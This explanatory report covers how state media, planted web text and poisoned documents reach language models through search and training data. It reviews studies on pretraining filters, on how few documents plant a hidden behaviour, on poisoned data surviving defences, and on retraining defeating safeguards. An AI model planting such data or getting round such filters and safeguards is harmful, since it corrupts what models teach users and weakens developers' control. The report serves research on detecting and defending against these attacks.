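In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with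 some warning. Almost all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream sources had not covered.

Alyukov and colleagues blame these gaps in reliable coverage, which they call data voids, more than deliberate manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting answers that described a claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, used only English and was run on a single day, so it can't rule out some influence through training, but it does show that the 33% figure is poor evidence of it.

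In an experiment quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers do not retrain their main models overnight, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching rather than learning it in training.

### State media in the training text

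The best evidence of influence through training comes from ordinary state-controlled news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese government-scripted and officially promoted articles with CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

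They then further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media and random Chinese web text had the same but weaker effect. As with the junk posts in the brain rot experiment, the articles probably had more effect because they came at the end of training.

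Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so the evidence for those models is indirect. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases, and Messing, one of the researchers, reports higher rates for newer models. In a blind comparison described on the project's website, Waight and colleagues found that 75.3% of the time, people rated the answer to a Chinese prompt as more favourable to China than the answer to the same prompt in English. Some of that gap may reflect what Chinese speakers write without state involvement.

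The team thinks the influence has so far been unintentional. When a government fills the web with free articles for its own citizens, many of them also end up in training sets, especially as other publishers restrict access. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the rest, so the original source is often hard to recognise.

### Filtering by subject

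Filters work best when the unwanted text has a recognisable subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on biology that could be relevant to weapons, using less dangerous stand-in questions to measure the models' knowledge of it. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

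The filtered models scored near chance on one form of the biology test and showed no loss of general ability. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This resistance matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can retrain them.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a document in the prompt supplied it. Combining retraining with supplied documents defeated every defence the team tried. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a few documents, than on general tendencies such as toxicity. That would fit the experiment in which training on some 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove.

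Anthropic got a smaller effect with a similar method. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss elsewhere. When the team added the classifier that had done best on its test documents to the filter, the dangerous-knowledge score rose slightly. The test documents were synthetic and may have differed too much from real web pages. Developers therefore can't be sure that a filter works until they have trained a model on the filtered text.

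In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. The advantage grew with scale. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

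These filters may let a planted document through because it need not be about a forbidden subject. Rewriting web pages with a model doesn't reliably remove planted material either. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of planted text but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Draganov and colleagues found that their poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, and they recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

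### What provenance records can do

If developers record where each document came from, they can exclude a source without judging its documents one by one. The TildeOpen developers, for example, filter out Russian state propaganda and cite official decisions such as those of Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to domains linked to Russian state media. Lists of blocked domains work only while a publisher uses known addresses. If the developer of a Chinese model blocked every known government and news site, 88% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found would remain.

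Different records answer different questions, and none of them shows that a text is harmless.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source log | Which site, seller or crawl supplied a document, and when | Whether a stranger added text to the page |
| Signed content | That the text has not changed since the holder of a key signed it | Whether the signer told the truth |
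| Dataset standard | The same facts about every collection, in a form that a program can search | Whether the compiler recorded them correctly |
| Teacher-model log | Which model and prompt produced a synthetic text | Whether the teacher has a fault nobody has found |

A state news agency could sign all its articles and keep perfect provenance records, and the text could still mislead a model trained on it. For model-generated text, a record of which model produced it is useful even when the text looks harmless, because a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.

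Provenance records are more useful after someone has found a fault. Suppose a developer has trained a model on 1,000 sources, and 250 documents planted in one of them have given it a hidden behaviour. The developer can train a small test model on half the sources, see whether the behaviour appears, then divide the half responsible and repeat the test. Ten rounds are enough to find the source, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

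Without source labels, the developer would have to split the documents at random, putting about 125 planted ones in each half. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, so the behaviour might appear in neither half and the search could fail in the first round.

This method works only if the developer knows what behaviour to look for and the planted documents share a source. It would fail against comments scattered across thousands of websites. To counter those, Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing dated copies of a page to find text that strangers have added. All three require the developer to keep information that ordinary text extraction discards.

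### Strict filters when text is scarce

Scarcity could weaken filtering, because each discarded token costs more when a developer has none to spare. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and a safety filter removes 10% of them. If the training run needs only 5 trillion, the filter costs no training text at all. If the run already uses everything, the developer can keep it at the same length by repeating the remaining 9 trillion tokens a little more. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text gives the cost:

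| Passes before filtering | Value before filtering (trillions of fresh tokens) | Value after filtering | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.04% |
| 4 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 1.3% |
| 40 | 151.8 | 139.4 | 8.2% |

A developer that makes four passes over its text loses the equivalent of about six days of growth in training compute at the current rate. Only a developer that already repeats its text dozens of times loses nearly the full 10%, and overfitting could make the true loss higher.

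The experiments are consistent with this account but hardly test it. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the filtered text by repeating a small part of what remained, and saw no general loss in performance. Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool, so their result assumes the developer has spare text.

These averages do not show the losses in particular subjects. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data, the list of terms flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 4.96%. Nearly half the flagged documents were therefore harmless by the classifier's standard, and many were presumably useful science. Rathi and Radford argue that this kind of precision matters most when data is limited. A better classifier can reduce the conflict between filtering for safety and keeping scarce data, and it takes little computation.

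The conflict is harder to avoid in languages with little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Removing it would shrink an already small collection by more than a sixth, but keeping it would give governments a large influence over what the model learns in that language.

Scarcity may push developers to loosen quality filters more than safety filters, because quality filters remove far more text. If a developer dropped the quality filter in Graf and colleagues' pipeline, about twice as many pages with planted comments would get through. More pages without planted comments would get through too, so the planted share might hardly change. But the risk would still rise for a behaviour that depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share.

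There is no direct evidence that any developer has loosened its filters because it was short of text. O'Brien and colleagues note that frontier developers mention filtering harmful content without saying precisely what they removed or how much. To settle the question, a developer would have to publish the share of data that each filter removed for successive models and any changes to the filters' thresholds.
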